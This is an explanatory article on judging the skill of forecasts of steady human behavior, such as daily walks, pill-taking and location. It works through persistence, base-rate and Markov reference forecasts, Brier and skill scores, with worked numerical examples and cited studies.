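# How to tell whether a forecast of steady human behavior has real skill

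## Why "same as yesterday" is hard to beat

Forecast verification means judging how good forecasts were by comparing them with what later happened. A forecast is any statement about an outcome not yet observed by the forecaster, which may be a weather service, a doctor or a computer model. Meteorologists developed many of the methods, starting with a dispute over tornado predictions in 1884. The methods also apply to forecasts of what people do, such as whether a patient takes a pill tomorrow, how long a student sleeps or where a commuter goes next.

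People mostly do today what they did yesterday, so a forecaster who predicts "no change" every day will look good without having learned anything about the person. Meteorologists call this the persistence forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last observed one. They also use a base-rate forecast, which they call climatology and which always predicts the long-run frequency or mean. *The "Climatology" Technique*, a set of teaching notes from Northern Vermont University, describes persistence as "hard to beat" over minutes to hours and reserves the word "skill" for forecasts that do better than persistence or climatology. For some human behaviors, persistence stays hard to beat for days.

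### One person over 1,000 days

Suppose a person either takes a walk on a given day (1) or does not (0). They walk on 80% of days, so the base rate is 0.8. The chance of a walk is 0.95 the day after a walk but only 0.2 the day after no walk. These probabilities are consistent with the base rate, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The correlation of a series with its own earlier values is its autocorrelation. One day apart, this person's is 0.75, which for a two-state series is just the difference between the two chances, 0.95 − 0.2. A value of 0 would mean that yesterday carries no information about today, and a value of 1 that the person never changes. Over 1,000 days the expected counts are these:

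| | Today 1 | Today 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday 1 | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Yesterday 0 | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A change day is a day when the behavior differs from the day before. There are 80 change days, or 8% of all days, made up of 40 drops and 40 rises. Drops and rises have to match in the long run because nobody can stop twice without starting again in between.

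Suppose two forecasters have never met the person. One predicts "yes" every day and is right on 800 days, or 80%. The other predicts persistence and is right on the 760 days when a 1 follows a 1 and the 160 days when a 0 follows a 0, which makes 920 days, or 92%. The first forecaster needs to know only that 1 is the more common state, and the second needs only the latest entry in the record. Someone who interviewed the person at length, built a model of their motives and got 91% of days right would have done worse than the forecaster who repeated yesterday's entry.

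Persistence beats "always yes" only because of the autocorrelation. If the same person still did the thing on 80% of days, but each day was an independent draw, persistence would be right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), 12 points below "always yes". Which simple forecast is harder to beat therefore depends on the behavior.

Real records can look much like the example. In *Assessment of Demographic and Socio-Behavioral Factors on Adherence to HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* (2019), Mallayasamy, Chaturvedula and colleagues analyzed data from electronic pill containers that logged each opening by 920 people in Kenya and Uganda who were taking a daily pill to prevent HIV infection. Across about 312,000 pairs of consecutive days, people took the pill on 89% of the days that followed a dose and 28% of the days that followed a miss. On those counts, "same as yesterday" is right 84% of the time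 and "always taken" is right 72% of the time.

Those figures pool everyone, so some of the apparent steadiness comes from differences between people, because reliable pill-takers have long runs of 1s and unreliable ones have long runs of 0s. But those differences can't explain all of it. Mallayasamy and colleagues also simulated a model in which each person had their own probability of taking the pill on any day, regardless of what they did the day before. It produced about 42,000 switches from taking to missing, compared with 24,431 in the real data. A model that took the previous day into account produced about 24,700.

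Some people break the pattern. In *Evaluating digital medicine ingestion data from seriously mentally ill patients*, Knights, Heidary and colleagues (2019) followed 77 patients whose pills contained a sensor, typically for about eight weeks. Seventeen of them (22%) took the next dose after every miss. For these patients, persistence is wrong twice per miss, on the missed day and the day after, while "always yes" is wrong once.

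### The vocabulary of a good forecast

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right, is simple to understand but easy to misread. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research center, warns in its verification guide that the most common category heavily influences the score. If one outcome occurs on 80% of days, anyone can get 80% accuracy by always forecasting it.

A probability forecast gives a chance, such as 0.8, in place of a flat yes or no. No single day can prove a 0.8 right or wrong, so it needs a different kind of score. The usual one goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1:

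$$B = \frac{(p_1 - x_1)^2 + (p_2 - x_2)^2 + \dots + (p_n - x_n)^2}{n}$$

Here $B$ is the Brier score, $p_1$ the forecast probability for the first day, $x_1$ that day's outcome, and $n$ the number of days. Lower scores are better. Suppose the person's next five days go 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Forecasting 0.8 every day gives a squared error of 0.04 on four days and 0.64 on the third, for a mean of 0.16. Forecasting 1.0 every day gives no error on four days and an error of 1 on the third, for a mean of 0.20. Neither forecast distinguishes one day from another, but the first scores better because it allows for uncertainty.

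Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, argued that a forecaster with no skill should give the base rate instead of announcing the most common outcome with certainty. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Brier's original version adds up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, while giving a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. In the 0-to-1 form, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

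A good Brier score depends on calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if the behavior occurs about as often as the forecasts imply, so it should occur on about 80% of the days given a 0.8. Resolution is how much the frequency of the behavior differs between days given different forecasts. A constant 0.8 for the person in the example has perfect calibration and no resolution. A forecaster who gives 0.95 after a 1 and 0.2 after a 0 is just as well calibrated, and also sorts the days into two groups with different outcome frequencies. A forecaster who gives 0.1 before days when the behavior nearly always happens and 0.9 before days when it nearly never does has high resolution but terrible calibration. The Brier score splits exactly into a part for calibration, a part for resolution, and a part for how variable the outcomes are.

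Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, a simple forecast whose score counts as zero skill. The choice of reference matters a lot. If a forecaster gets 93% of the person's days right, the same forecasts are 13 points ahead of "always yes" but only one point ahead of persistence ("same as yesterday").

### Easy targets

A forecaster can be accurate because nearly any sensible guess would succeed, or because they have information about the outcome that simple guesses lack. Accuracy alone can't separate the two cases. CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. Research on human movement shows how far accuracy can mislead.

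Early studies of phone records concluded that an ideal algorithm could predict a person's whereabouts in the next hour about 93% of the time. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, redid the calculation with location data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study. At a similar scale, with hourly steps and map squares 1.7 km wide, always predicting that a person would stay where they were was right 88.3% of the time, against a theoretical ceiling of 95.5%. Most of the predictability therefore came from people staying put. When Ikanovic and Mollgaard looked only at where people went when they moved, the ceiling fell to about 71%, and a simple rule that picked the place that had most often followed the current one was right 40% of the time.

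The design of a test can also make the target easy or hard. Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, asked large language models to pick a Shenzhen resident's next destination from a list of 100 places, one of them correct. GPT-5.5 chose correctly 21.7% of the time when the wrong answers came from places close to the resident, and 64.3% of the time when they came from popular places across the city. Both tests used the same 300 people with the same histories, so the improvement can't reflect a better grasp of where these people go. On the full benchmark, the same change raised the accuracy of a rule that always picks the nearest place from 1.8% to 65.2%.

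The same issue comes up with self-reported well-being, scored from 0 to 6. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), a study of a workplace app that predicts questionnaire answers from activity data, reports a mean squared error of 0.78. Guessing at random gives 5.8, guessing the average answer of all participants gives 1.3, and guessing each participant's own average gives 0.85. The model's error is therefore 87% lower than that of random guessing, but only about 8% lower than that of guessing each participant's own average. Perhaps that 8% is worth having, but it is the only improvement that can be credited to the activity data.

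### Why people are steady

Habit is part of the reason "same as yesterday" is hard to beat. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025) describes habits as actions that familiar settings prompt automatically because people have learned to link the two. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing. By the participants' own reports, habit triggered 65% of their behaviors, and they carried out 88% of all their behaviors habitually. These self-reports deserve some caution, since people may not notice what triggers their behavior, but a setting that recurs daily and prompts the same response would help make one day resemble the next.

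Whole days follow routines, but they do not simply repeat. In *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines*, Luong and Aledavood (2026) used phone and wearable data from 1,086 people to sort over 153,000 person-days by sleep, movement and device use. Eight types of day were enough to describe each of the three groups they studied, and a person's two most common types made up about 58% of that person's days. But people cycled between types, and several of the rarer types tended to be followed by one dominant type rather than by another day of the same type. A person's usual type of day may well be a better guess than "same as yesterday", which is one reason to keep the base-rate forecast and the persistence forecast separate.

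Stable traits and slowly changing circumstances also make "same as yesterday" hard to beat. In the pill data of Mallayasamy and colleagues, people aged 25 or older had lower odds of stopping after a dose, and age changes little in a year. Problem drinking cut the odds of resuming after a miss by more than a third. A drinking problem or a partner's illness lasts for weeks or months and influences behavior in the same direction each day.

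Elaborate models add little to a "same as yesterday" forecast for some behaviors and a lot for others. *WELD* (2025), a study of the emotions of a small workplace team, tested several ways to forecast the group's daily mood over a held-out period of 90 days. Yesterday's value beat every more flexible model, even though it explained only 9% of the variance. *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting* (Nicolaou, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks with repeating the last observed value, up to eight days ahead, for 200 people whose data were not used in training. At eight days, the best network cut the error on step counts by 67% on average. On sleep, which is far more regular, the same network cut the error by only 1%, and at least four of the others did worse than repeating the last value.

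### Two opposite mistakes

A weak baseline can make a system seem to have skill it lacks. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, trained standard models to predict from phone location data whether people were stressed or happy on a given day. The models looked impressive against a baseline that assigned everyone the same state, so the researchers also compared them with a personal baseline, which guesses each person's own most frequent state every day. For stress among 15 students, the personal baseline was wrong 29.2% of the time and the best model 29.1%. For happiness in a second group, the baseline was wrong 16.5% of the time and the model 18.7%. The models did not reliably beat the personal baseline in any of the six comparisons. About 77% of the published studies they reviewed had ignored each person's usual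 state. Their samples were small and not clinical, and they note that patients with mood disorders may vary more from day to day. That would make the personal baseline easier to beat, but it would still be the right comparison.

The opposite mistake is to miss skill that a headline score hides, and the best example is still the 1884 dispute over tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were right. G. K. Gilbert then pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

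Finley was therefore less accurate than the constant rule of never forecasting a tornado. But a tornado came on 28 of the 100 occasions when Finley forecast one, and on only 23 of the 2,703 occasions when he forecast none. That difference, 28% against less than 1%, is a great deal of resolution. Finley caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while the constant rule catches none. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a fairer measure that same year: the share of tornadoes the forecaster caught, minus the share of tornado-free occasions that drew a false alarm. Finley scores 0.52 on it and the constant rule scores 0. The person in the example has 80 change days in 1,000. A forecaster who could see some of them coming, but also raised a few false alarms, might fall short of persistence's 92% accuracy just as Finley fell short of 98.2%.

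## Choosing the forecast that counts as zero skill

A reference forecast should be so simple that nobody would pay for it, but several forecasts meet that description. For the person who walks on 80% of days, the weakest is a forecast of 0.5 every day. It always misses by 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.25. The base-rate forecast of 0.8 misses by 0.2 on the 800 days with a walk and by 0.8 on the other 200, so it scores 0.16. The persistence forecast is 1 after a day with a walk and 0 after a day without one. It misses by 1 on the 80 days that differ from the day before and by 0 on the other 920, so it scores 0.08.

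The strongest of the four is a Markov forecast, which predicts today's state from yesterday's state alone. The forecaster estimates its probabilities from past data by counting how often a walk followed a walk and how often a walk followed a day without one. For this person, the two frequencies are 0.95 and 0.2. Over 1,000 days, the squared errors add up to 38 on days after a walk and 32 on days after no walk, which gives a score of 70/1,000, or 0.07.

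| Reference | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 every day | 0.25 |
| Base rate | 0.8 every day | 0.16 |
| Persistence | 1 after a walk, 0 after none | 0.08 |
| Markov | 0.95 after a walk, 0.2 after none | 0.07 |

Suppose an app predicts the person's walks from phone data and scores 0.075. Its error is 70% lower than the coin flip's, 53% lower than the base rate's and 6% lower than persistence's. But its error is 7% higher than that of the Markov forecast, which needs only yesterday's entry and two frequencies.

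### One formula for the errors

The scores of the base rate, persistence and Markov forecasts depend only on the behavior's variance $V$ and its autocorrelation $r$. The variance is the mean squared distance from the long-run mean. For a yes-or-no behavior, it equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, which here is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The autocorrelation here is 0.75.

Take any forecast that starts at the mean $m$ and moves some fraction $a$ of the way toward yesterday's value. If $a$ is 0, this is the base-rate forecast. If $a$ is 1, it is persistence. The error is today's distance from the mean, minus $a$ times yesterday's distance from the mean. Squaring it and averaging over many days gives three terms: $V$ from today's distance, $a^2V$ from yesterday's, and $-2arV$ from their product, because the average product of the two distances is $rV$ by the definition of autocorrelation.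 So the mean squared error is

$$(1 - 2ar + a^2)V = (1 - r^2)V + (a - r)^2V$$

The right-hand side shows that the error is smallest when $a$ equals $r$, because the second term then vanishes. The three references follow directly:

- The base rate ($a = 0$) has an error of $V$.
- Persistence ($a = 1$) has an error of $2(1 - r)V$.
- The optimal mix of the two ($a = r$) has an error of $(1 - r^2)V$.

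Persistence beats the base rate only when $2(1 - r)$ is less than 1, which means $r$ must exceed 0.5. Below that, yesterday's value is still informative, but repeating it in full adds more error from yesterday's random variation than it removes. The optimal mix of the two beats both unless $r$ is exactly 0, when it equals the base rate, or exactly 1, when it equals persistence.

For a numerical quantity, the optimal mix of persistence and the base rate is called damped persistence. Suppose someone sleeps seven hours on average, with a night-to-night autocorrelation of 0.3, and slept five hours last night. Persistence predicts five hours for tonight, the base rate predicts seven, and damped persistence predicts 7 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. If the variance is one squared hour, the mean squared errors are 1.4 for persistence, 1 for the base rate and 0.91 for damped persistence. For a yes-or-no behavior,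 the same arithmetic gives the Markov forecast. If someone walks on 80% of days, with a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.75, the chance of a walk is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.95 the day after a walk and 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2 the day after none.

Mixing the base rate with persistence, as the Markov forecast does, can help more in real records than in the example. The pooled pill data of Mallayasamy and colleagues imply an autocorrelation of 0.61 (0.89 − 0.28). The error would then be about 0.20 for the base rate, 0.16 for persistence and 0.13 for the Markov forecast, so a system that learned only two frequencies could cut persistence's error by a fifth.

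Meteorologists had these results by the early 1960s, but Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, noted with some surprise that they had barely affected how anyone verified forecasts. Forecasters generally agreed that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, yet they kept using the base rate or persistence instead of a mix of the two, which is more accurate than either. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if forecasters switched to the mix.

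Some fields have since taken this advice. The mix is now a recommended reference for forecasts of sunlight at solar plants. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (Voyant, Notton and colleagues, 2022) describes it as easy to implement, with no training phase. It needs only a mean and an autocorrelation, which anyone can compute from a modest record of a person's behavior.

All of this assumes that the mean, variance and autocorrelation stay constant. After someone quits smoking, their long-run mean no longer describes them, and a forecast that pulls toward it will do worse than a persistence forecast.

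### Why beating persistence is not enough

In *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, Briggs and Ruppert (2003) call skill against a Markov forecast "different and more demanding" than skill against persistence. They used 321 day-ahead rain forecasts for Oklahoma City from each of two media outlets. It rained on 27% of the days after a wet day and 19% of the days after a dry one. Dry weather was therefore more likely whatever had happened the day before, so the best naive yes-or-no forecast was always "dry".

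Persistence does badly on such data because it forecasts rain after every wet day and is wrong nearly three quarters of those times. By Briggs and Ruppert's counts, it was right on about 70% of days, compared with 84% for the better of the two outlets and 79% for "always dry". The better outlet therefore beat persistence by 14 points but the best naive forecast by only five. Both outlets beat "always dry", so their skill was real, but the comparison with persistence made the better outlet's lead look almost three times as large.

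For the person who walks, persistence is also the best naive yes-or-no forecast, since the chance of a walk is above one half after a day with a walk (0.95) and below it after a day without one (0.2). The two forecasts can differ when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a case Briggs and Ruppert also cover. Suppose a wrong "no" carries a penalty of 9 points and a wrong "yes" a penalty of 1, perhaps because somebody has to be there when the person sets out. The best naive forecast is then "yes" whenever the chance of a walk is above 10%, which for this person is every day. Over 1,000 days, always forecasting "yes" is wrong 200 times, for a penalty of 200. Persistence makes 40 mistakes of each kind, for a penalty of 400. A forecaster with a penalty of 300 would beat persistence but do worse than always forecasting "yes".

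### Looking further ahead

Yesterday's entry becomes less informative the further ahead the forecast reaches. If each day's state depends only on the previous day's, the autocorrelation over $h$ days is $r^h$, so the person's 0.75 falls to 0.56 at two days and 0.42 at three. The error formulas still hold with the $h$-day autocorrelation in place of $r$. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the formula for the mix this way, at any lag, in *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States*.

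| Days ahead | Autocorrelation | Base rate | Persistence | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.185 | 0.132 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.277 | 0.157 |

The base rate becomes more accurate than persistence between the second and third day, when the autocorrelation drops below 0.5. A paper that compared week-ahead forecasts only with persistence could report a 40% lower error for a system that always forecast 0.8. At long lead times, the mean squared error of persistence approaches twice the variance, here 0.32, while that of the Markov forecast approaches the base rate's 0.16. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) gives the same limit for weather, where the root-mean-square error of persistence approaches $\sqrt{2}$ times that of climatology, and counts a forecast as useful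 only if it beats both.

The crossover comes later when forecasts are scored by accuracy. Persistence is right 81.5% of the time three days ahead, against 80% for "always yes", and first falls behind at four days. The best simple forecast therefore depends on the score as well as the horizon.

Even professional forecasters can do worse than the reference forecast at long range. Briggs and Ruppert checked 63 days of rain forecasts for New York's Central Park in the winter of 2000–2001, including some that Accuweather issued 14 days ahead. Users of those two-week forecasts would have done better with the best naive forecast, whatever forecast errors cost them.

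Weekly routines violate the assumption that autocorrelation declines steadily. For a commuter who goes to the office from Monday to Friday and stays home at weekends, persistence is wrong every Saturday and Monday, so it scores 2/7, or 0.286, which is worse than the base rate's 0.204. The Markov forecast gives a 0.8 probability of going to the office after an office day and 0.5 after a day at home, and scores 0.186. Repeating the entry from seven days earlier gives a perfect score as long as there are no holidays. An app that had learned only the days of the week would appear highly skilled against all the references in the first table.

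Solar forecasters face the same problem. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), a review of the field, lists the usual baselines. One repeats the output from the same time on the previous day, and another uses the average for the same month and hour. "Smart persistence" assumes that cloudiness stays the same while the sun follows its daily course, so it carries over the clear-sky index, the ratio of actual sunlight to what a cloudless sky would give.

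Smart persistence for human behavior assumes that today's departure from the usual value for that weekday will carry over to tomorrow. If someone usually walks 9,000 steps on Wednesdays and 5,000 on Thursdays, and took 10,000 this Wednesday, smart persistence predicts 6,000 for Thursday. Damping the departure with an autocorrelation of 0.5 lowers the prediction to 5,500.

### What the reference may use

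A sensible rule is that the reference may use anything that anyone could know without effort when the forecast is issued. The day of the week qualifies, and so does the person's own record if the forecaster has it, in which case the reference can use that person's frequencies instead of the population's. The training site EUMeTrain, in *Skill Scores*, similarly describes the standard forecast as one that is usually available to the forecaster and takes no effort or knowledge to prepare. Voyant and colleagues add that a reference should work on any kind of series and require no special expertise, and that if several candidates qualify, the most accurate should be used.

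A comparison is fair only if the app's forecast and the reference forecast use data up to the same time. If an app predicts at noon whether the person will walk tomorrow, and today's walk usually happens in the evening, the last complete entry is yesterday's, two days before the target. The references to beat are then 0.14 for persistence and 0.109 for the Markov forecast, not 0.08 and 0.07. Solar forecasters allow for this gap. The day-ahead smart persistence forecast in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, for example, carries over the value from 48 hours earlier. Conversely, if the app uses data up to midnight and the reference stops at noon, part of the app's apparent skill comes only from fresher data.

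The rule also excludes any reference that uses the base rate of the test period, because that rate isn't known until the test is over and gives the reference an unfair advantage over the forecaster. The advantage can be small. *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks* (Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland, 2022) reports only slight differences, when tested on 2020 data, between references fitted to 2019 data and references fitted to the 2020 data itself. The difference could be much larger with a few weeks of one person's behavior than with a year of sunlight.

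### Reporting more than one reference

Even with the rule in place, it is worth reporting several references, because the best one depends on the score and a forecaster can't always know which score a reader cares about. Alonso-Suárez and colleagues compared references for sunlight forecasts at four sites in South America. By root-mean-square error, the mix of persistence and base rate was the hardest to beat at every horizon and nearly matched a regression on the last five observations. By mean absolute error, plain persistence was competitive up to about three hours ahead.

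For the person who walks, persistence has an absolute error of 0.08 and the Markov forecast has 0.14, so the Markov forecast looks much worse even though it is better. Absolute error rewards forecasters for rounding their probabilities to 0 or 1, which is one reason to prefer a proper scoring rule for probabilities. If only absolute errors are available, persistence is the harder of the two to beat in this example.

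Monthly temperatures in the Netherlands show a similar reversal, with persistence worse than the base rate on one score and better than chance on another. *An explanation of persistence in monthly mean temperatures in the Netherlands* (van den Dool and Nap, 1981) calls persistence a "lazy man's forecast" that laborious methods hardly improve on. At De Bilt, an inland station, the correlation between one month's departure from normal temperature and the next month's peaks at about 0.4. By the error formula, persistence there has at least 1.2 times the squared error of the base rate. But when van den Dool and Nap sorted months into three equally likely classes (below normal, normal and above normal), repeating last month's class beat chance by six percentage points on average across 14 stations.

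The choice of reference forecast also affects how people perceive a system. In *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, Mittermaier (2007) compared a score measured against a random forecast with one measured against persistence, and concluded that persistence was the harder test of added value. A three-line table comparing a system with the base rate, persistence, and a Markov or damped forecast lets readers see whether the system still beats the strongest of them.

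### How often to take a reading

The time between readings affects persistence in the same way as the forecast horizon. Recording the walker's behavior every third day instead of every day lowers the autocorrelation from 0.75 to 0.42, even though the walker has not changed. Shortening the interval makes almost any behavior predictable, because it has less time to change.

In their Copenhagen study of phone-location data, Ikanovic and Mollgaard proposed a general rule that predictability approaches 100% as the time slots shrink toward zero or the map squares grow without limit. With squares 400 meters wide, the forecast that a person would stay put was right 70% to 91% of the time, depending only on the length of the slot.

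Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, ran the two kinds of test on the same people. They used location readings taken every 15 minutes from 454 students in the same Copenhagen project, covering between three months and a year for each student. They divided the map into squares about 50 meters wide and predicted which square each student would be in during the next 15-minute slot. Always naming the student's most visited square was right about 40% of the time for a typical student. A Markov model, which named the square that had most often followed the current one, was right about 70% of the time.

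Cuttone and colleagues suspected that the Markov model's large gain came mostly from predicting no movement, so they also tested the rule "same square as now". The rule did about as well as the model, and the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.993 across students. When the researchers lengthened the time slots to 30 and then 60 minutes, the Markov model's accuracy fell, because people had more time to leave.

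They then merged each student's readings into a sequence of stops, grouped nearby stops into places, and asked instead which place would come next. Since the next place always differs from the current one, predicting that the student will stay put is always wrong. The Markov model's accuracy fell to about 40%, the accuracy of always guessing the most-visited place fell to about 30%, and the theoretical maximum fell from about 95% to 68%. Between 20% and 25% of moves went to places the student had never visited, which no model that chooses from the student's past places can predict.

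Forecasting a person's location in the next time slot and forecasting the next place they go are both useful. A phone company predicting which mast will carry a call in 15 minutes needs the next slot, and "stay put" is a good forecast for that. A service that recommends restaurants needs the next place. Accuracy on the next slot is misleading when someone presents it as knowledge of where people go.

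The effect also differs between behaviors in the same data. Mollgaard, Lehmann and Mathiesen (2016), in *Correlations Between Human Mobility and Social Interaction Reveal General Activity Patterns*, recorded whether 638 students were calling, texting, moving or near another participant in each 15-minute slot. Calls occurred in only 2.7% of slots, so they used the measure Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts, on which a constant forecast scores 0. Repeating the current state captured most of what any model could predict about movement and proximity in the next slot, but much less for calls and texts, and for anything further ahead. A single reference for all four activities would have been too easy to beat for some and about right for others.

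Data processing can also make behavior look steadier than it was. In *Putting human behavior predictability in context*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2021) asked students in Trento where they were, what they were doing and with whom, and estimated how accurately an ideal forecaster could predict the answers. For the 156 students kept in the analysis, a forecaster who knew only how often each answer had occurred could reach 45% to 65% accuracy at best. One who also knew the order of past answers could reach 85% to 90%. But the students were asked every half hour for the first two weeks and every two hours after that, and Zhang and colleagues copied each two-hourly answer four times to make the two phases comparable. If the copies sit next to each other in the series, the copying guarantees that three of every four steps in the second phase show no change, and it accounts for some of the gain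 from knowing the order.

### Experts against naive forecasts

Simple reference forecasts can also be hard for experts to beat. The largest test of this in the social sciences is *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023). In May 2020, 86 teams of researchers received 39 months of past data for the United States and forecast monthly values for the next 12 months. They chose from 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each main party and several kinds of racial and gender bias. In a second round that November, 120 teams received six more months of data and forecast the next six months.

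The organizers compared the teams with three naive forecasts based on the same past data: the historical mean, a random walk (the last value plus changes drawn at random from the past) and a straight-line trend. In the first round, the teams significantly outperformed all three on one of the 12 measures, explicit gender–career bias. In the second round they did so on five, all measures of racial or gender bias. On political polarization in the second round, the straight-line trend had about half the teams' error. The teams beat a crowd of 802 members of the public on only four of the 12 measures.

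How badly the experts did depends on the reference forecast. Against the average of the three naive forecasts, instead of all three at once, the teams won on three measures in the first round and seven in the second. Another test in the study divides each forecast's error by the error that persistence made one month ahead in the past data. By that standard, the average team did worse than persistence on nine measures in the first round and eight in the second. But this test is harsh because it compares forecasts for up to a year ahead in a pandemic with one-month forecasts from calmer times, and the organizers warn that the pandemic makes such results unsurprising.

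On many measures, the teams' forecasts started from the last few data points, much as a persistence forecast does. Several of those measures then jumped in the first months of the pandemic and later drifted back toward their old levels, and the teams' errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six. Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. The teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

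Complex models, like experts, can fail to beat a forecast of no change. *Mind the naive forecast!* (2025) tested standard statistical methods and several kinds of neural network on exchange rates and stock prices, and none consistently beat it. On price indices, which are more predictable, many of the same methods beat that forecast by a significant margin. Most machine-learning studies of volatile data like exchange rates and stock prices had compared complex models only with each other, which produces a winner even if none of them has skill.

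## Computing a skill score that does not mislead

A skill score puts the comparison with a reference forecast into one number. It is one minus the forecast's error divided by the reference forecast's error:

$$S = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $B$ and $B_{\text{ref}}$ are the Brier scores of the forecast and the reference. A skill of 1, or 100%, means the forecast is perfect, and a skill of 0 means it scored the same as the reference. A negative skill means the reference did better, and there is no lower limit. For example, a forecast with half the reference's Brier score has a skill of 50%, and one with twice the reference's Brier score has a skill of −100%.

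### Two forecasters who see the same warning

Suppose that a warning sign, perhaps a late night, precedes some of the days when the walker stops. The sign appears on 50 of the 800 days that follow a walk. The person skips the walk on 20 of those 50 days and on 20 of the other 750. Two forecasters, Model A and Model B, both see the sign but turn it into different probabilities:

| Kind of day | Days | Walks | Model A | Model B |
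|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a walk, warning | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| After a walk, no warning | 750 | 730 | 0.973 | 1.0 |
| After no walk | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Model A's probabilities match how often the person walks on each kind of day. Its squared errors add up to 12 on the warned days, 19.5 on the unwarned days and 32 on the days after no walk, which gives a Brier score of 0.0635. Model B's probabilities are far too extreme, and its squared errors on the same three kinds of day add up to 24.5, 20 and 40, which gives a score of 0.0845.

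| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0635 | 0.0845 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Skill against a coin flip | 75% | 66% |
| Skill against the base rate | 60% | 47% |
| Skill against persistence | 21% | −6% |
| Skill against the Markov forecast | 9% | −21% |

A paper could truthfully report a skill of 47% for Model B, even though the model does worse than repeating yesterday's entry. Model A beats the Markov forecast, the strongest of the four references. Model B is worth repairing because its fault is in its probabilities, not its information.

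Many papers report skill only against the base rate, but a reader who knows the autocorrelation $r$ can use that figure to check the forecast against the other references. By the error formulas for the references, a forecast beats the Markov forecast only if its skill against the base rate exceeds $r^2$, and beats persistence only if that skill exceeds $2r - 1$. With an autocorrelation of 0.75, the thresholds are 56% and 50%, so Model A's skill of 60% is above both and Model B's 47% is below both.

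### What common metrics reward

Most studies of behavior report some other metric, and persistence does well on all the usual ones when behavior is steady. In the table, F1, AUC, kappa and correlation each have a best value of 1.

| Forecast | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Kappa | Correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 80% | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined | 0.16 |
| Persistence | 92% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
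| Markov | 92% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Model A | 92% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.0635 |
| Model B | 91% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.0845 |

Accuracy depends only on whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%. Model A lowers its forecast to 0.6 on warned days, which still counts as "yes", so it makes the same yes-or-no forecasts as persistence. Its accuracy is therefore no higher, even though the warning sign appears on half of the days when the person stops.

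F1 combines the share of "yes" forecasts that come true with the share of walks that were forecast. It ignores correct forecasts of "no", so it mostly rewards predicting the common state. Always forecasting "yes" scores 0.89. If F1 is computed for the rare state, a day without a walk, always forecasting "yes" scores 0, but persistence and Model B still score 0.80.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce if the forecaster said "yes" and "no" just as often but at random. Meteorologists call it the Heidke skill score, and CAWCR notes that random chance is usually not the best forecast to compare with. Always predicting the more common state earns a kappa of zero, but persistence, which predicts that the last state will continue, can still score well when behavior is steady. When a series has the same share of 1s throughout, the kappa of persistence equals the autocorrelation,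 here 0.75, so researchers who grade kappa on a fixed scale would be grading how steady the person is.

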